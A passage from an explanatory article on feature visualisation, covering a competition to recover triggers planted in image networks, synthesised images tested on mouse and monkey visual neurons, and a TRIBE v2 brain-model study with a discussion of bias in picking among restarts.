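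The competition also repeated the multiple-choice test, and RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the retrained generator, beat the previous record of 49%. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. FEUD synthesises a trigger, describes it in words and then redraws it with a diffusion model, so it has a far stronger prior than Prototype Generation. Methods with strong priors again ranked higher when the hidden answer was a familiar object.

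TextCAVs produces no images. It measures how sensitive a category is to each of a list of concepts given as words, then ranks the concepts by how much this sensitivity differs between the faulty network and an ordinary one. Its perfect score on the secret triggers shows that these faults could be found without images. RFLA-Gen2 also used an ordinary network for comparison, which someone investigating an unfamiliar network may not have.

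No method in either round reliably revealed the styles. The competition report by Casper and colleagues leaves open whether current methods cannot capture a style or whether people cannot recognise one from such images.

### Images shown to animals

Planting a fault in an artificial network gives experimenters a known answer to test against. With a living neuron, they can test a synthesised image by showing it to the animal and recording the neuron's response. Three teams published such experiments in 2019.

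Neuroscientists at Baylor College of Medicine, the University of Tübingen and other institutions showed each of five awake mice about 5,000 photographs while recording more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, chose 150 neurons per mouse that were reliable and well predicted, and ran the usual search on the model of each one. Over the following days they showed the resulting images to the same neurons.

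Textbooks describe such neurons as preferring a Gabor patch, a small set of blurred stripes at one angle. The synthesised images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes. The team compared them with several alternatives, matched for brightness and contrast:

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
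|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image of a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The advantage over photographs is real but modest, since most of the neurons showed no significant difference. The best photographs closely resembled the synthesised images, so in this case the search had found something that occurs in natural scenes. The synthesised images also contradicted what researchers expected to see.

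Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, targeted V4, an area further along the visual pathway, in macaque monkeys. They too synthesised images with an artificial network that modelled the brain. They succeeded in pushing the activity at a single recording site beyond its naturally occurring level. They also tried to control many sites independently, and describe the control they achieved as unprecedented, though not yet perfect.

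Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that strongly activate neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area associated with recognising objects. They guided the search with each neuron's recorded responses instead of a model of the neuron. Over many rounds, a generator produced images from numerical codes, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the codes for the images that had made the neuron fire most. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others fitted no clear category.

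The generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, so it may have supplied some of the animal-like appearance. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study that used the same kind of generator, reports that it can also produce images that do not resemble any object. The evolved images without a clear category support this. But the study also says that many of the contours, spots and textures the generator can draw are reminiscent of objects in photographs.

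### What a strong response proves

A strong recorded response shows that the image drives the cell. This is a more demanding test than a high activation in an artificial network, where the search raises the activation directly and can exploit any flaw in the network. In the mouse and V4 experiments, the search ran on a model, and the images were then tested on real neurons. An image that only exploited a flaw in the model would probably have failed.

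The cell's response does not prove that a person has described the image correctly. If an evolved image looks like a face and the cell fires strongly, the cell may be responding to two dark spots on a pale background, which the viewer sees as eyes. To check the description, an experimenter would have to record the cell's responses to new images based on it, such as faces without dark spots and dark spots without a face. Cammarata and colleagues did the equivalent for GoogLeNet's curve detectors with their drawings.

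Such descriptions often fail. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The paper suggests that these neurons detect smaller features that recur across objects but are hard for people to isolate when looking at a whole scene.

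The strongest response also doesn't show how the cell treats other images, which is consistent with the proofs by Geirhos and colleagues. Ponce and colleagues did find that an image's similarity to the evolved one helped predict a neuron's response to it. Because a program can measure similarity without naming anything in either image, this finding supports the evolved image's usefulness more than any description of it. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) goes beyond a single best image by using the mouse procedure to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact.

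People can also use a model to control brain activity without understanding how the model works. Neuroscience News, in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, quotes one of the V4 researchers as saying, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

Hand-picked stimuli, such as the Gabor patches in the mouse experiment, also reflect human expectations. According to *XDream*, which describes the method Ponce and colleagues used, neuroscientists have traditionally chosen images by intuition, theory and luck, and may have missed what their neurons prefer.

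### A model of the human brain

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (May 2026) tests feature visualisation against established neuroscience. TRIBE v2 takes the activations of a network trained on video and predicts the activity a brain scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Two researchers at Duke University synthesised still images for seven brain regions whose preferred stimuli are well known. They object to using image generators for this, because a face in the result might come from the generator.

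Their program maximises

a<sub>target</sub>(x) − a<sub>rest</sub>(x) − λ‖S‖²

where a<sub>target</sub> is the average predicted activity in the chosen region, a<sub>rest</sub> is the average over the rest of the cortex and S is the list of waves that make up the image. The second term discourages images that excite the whole cortex. The third is a mild penalty, for which the researchers chose the smallest λ that visibly suppressed fine texture. They also used a coarse grid of waves and no colour. The search therefore had no learned prior, but human judgement had already helped to set the ones it did have.

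They ran the search five times for each region, from different random starts and with the same settings throughout.

| Region | Known preference | What the researchers saw in the images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges at particular angles | Dense small edges and swirls |
| V2 and V3 | Contours and textures | Similar patterns, larger in V3 |
| V4 | Curves, fragments of shapes, patches of colour | Curves two to three times the scale of those in V1 |
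| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Parts resembling eyes, noses and mouths |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines |

The streaks for MT are the most surprising result, since a still image contains no motion. The researchers compare them to a long-exposure photograph and note that still pictures implying movement also activate this region in people. They are more cautious about the place area, where they see lines but no recognisable scenes, and do not claim to have found what it responds to most strongly.

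The researchers judged the recovery mainly by interpreting the images themselves, and they knew which region each image was for. Someone who did not know might have called the MT streaks fur or an explosion. A fair test would ask people without that knowledge to match the 35 images to descriptions of the seven regions. Random guesses would be right one time in seven.

The predicted activations provide a check that does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the images. In five of the seven cases, the image excited its own region more than it excited any of the other six. The image for V3 excited V4 more (0.251 against 0.179), and the image for V2 excited V1 slightly more (0.158 against 0.138), although the paper lists only V3 as an exception. These failures are understandable because the neighbouring areas have similar preferences. But the activations show only that the images are selective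 within the model, not whether "face" or "motion" is the right word for them.

The known answers also describe the brain, whereas the images come from a model of it. If the lines in the image for the place area are a failure, either TRIBE v2 has not learned that the region prefers scenes or the visualisation has not shown that it has. Running photographs of scenes and of single objects through the model would help to show which. The researchers made a similar comparison for the face area, but with only one photograph of a face. The synthesised image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the photograph's 0.080. This gap suggests that the image is an exaggerated stimulus, unlike the faces people see.

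### Choosing among the restarts

The strongest run for the face area did not give the clearest face, and the researchers followed their own advice to select pictures by inspection. They replaced one of the five pictures in their main figure with the clearest face their method had ever produced, and they say so in the caption.

This is the outer loop that Crook describes, because someone who knows the region prefers faces picks the most face-like picture. Suppose a region has nothing to do with faces, but one run in five happens to look vaguely like a face. Someone who makes five runs and shows the most face-like one will have a "face" to show 67% of the time. The chance that four given runs all look like faces is only one in 625.

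The four pictures the researchers kept therefore matter more than the one they replaced. According to the paper, facial features appeared in every run, though their arrangement varied, and the other regions were just as consistent. Selection cannot explain a category that appears in every run. The priors are also an unlikely explanation, because the same settings produced streaks for one region and straight lines for another. The inspection affected how clear the published face looks, but probably not whether the model associates the region with faces.

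However, stability across the five runs is limited evidence, because they share one model, one set of priors and one pair of readers, and an error in any of these would recur in all five. The settings are also not fully independent of the known answer. The paper compares settings only for the face area, where the researchers preferred grey images to coloured ones because the coloured ones had a layer of fine texture over the face, even though they reached almost the same activation (0.343). The researchers judged the grey version a more faithful measure of the response to faces, which makes sense only if one already knows that the region responds more strongly to faces. The same settings are a fairer test for MT and the other regions.

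Choosing the run with the highest activation would not have been neutral either, because it can favour the runs that exploit fine texture best. A researcher who wants one picture for an article could pick a run at random or by a rule fixed in advance, and print the others beside it. This matters most when nobody knows what a region or unit responds to most strongly, because choosing the clearest picture then means choosing the one that best fits a guess.
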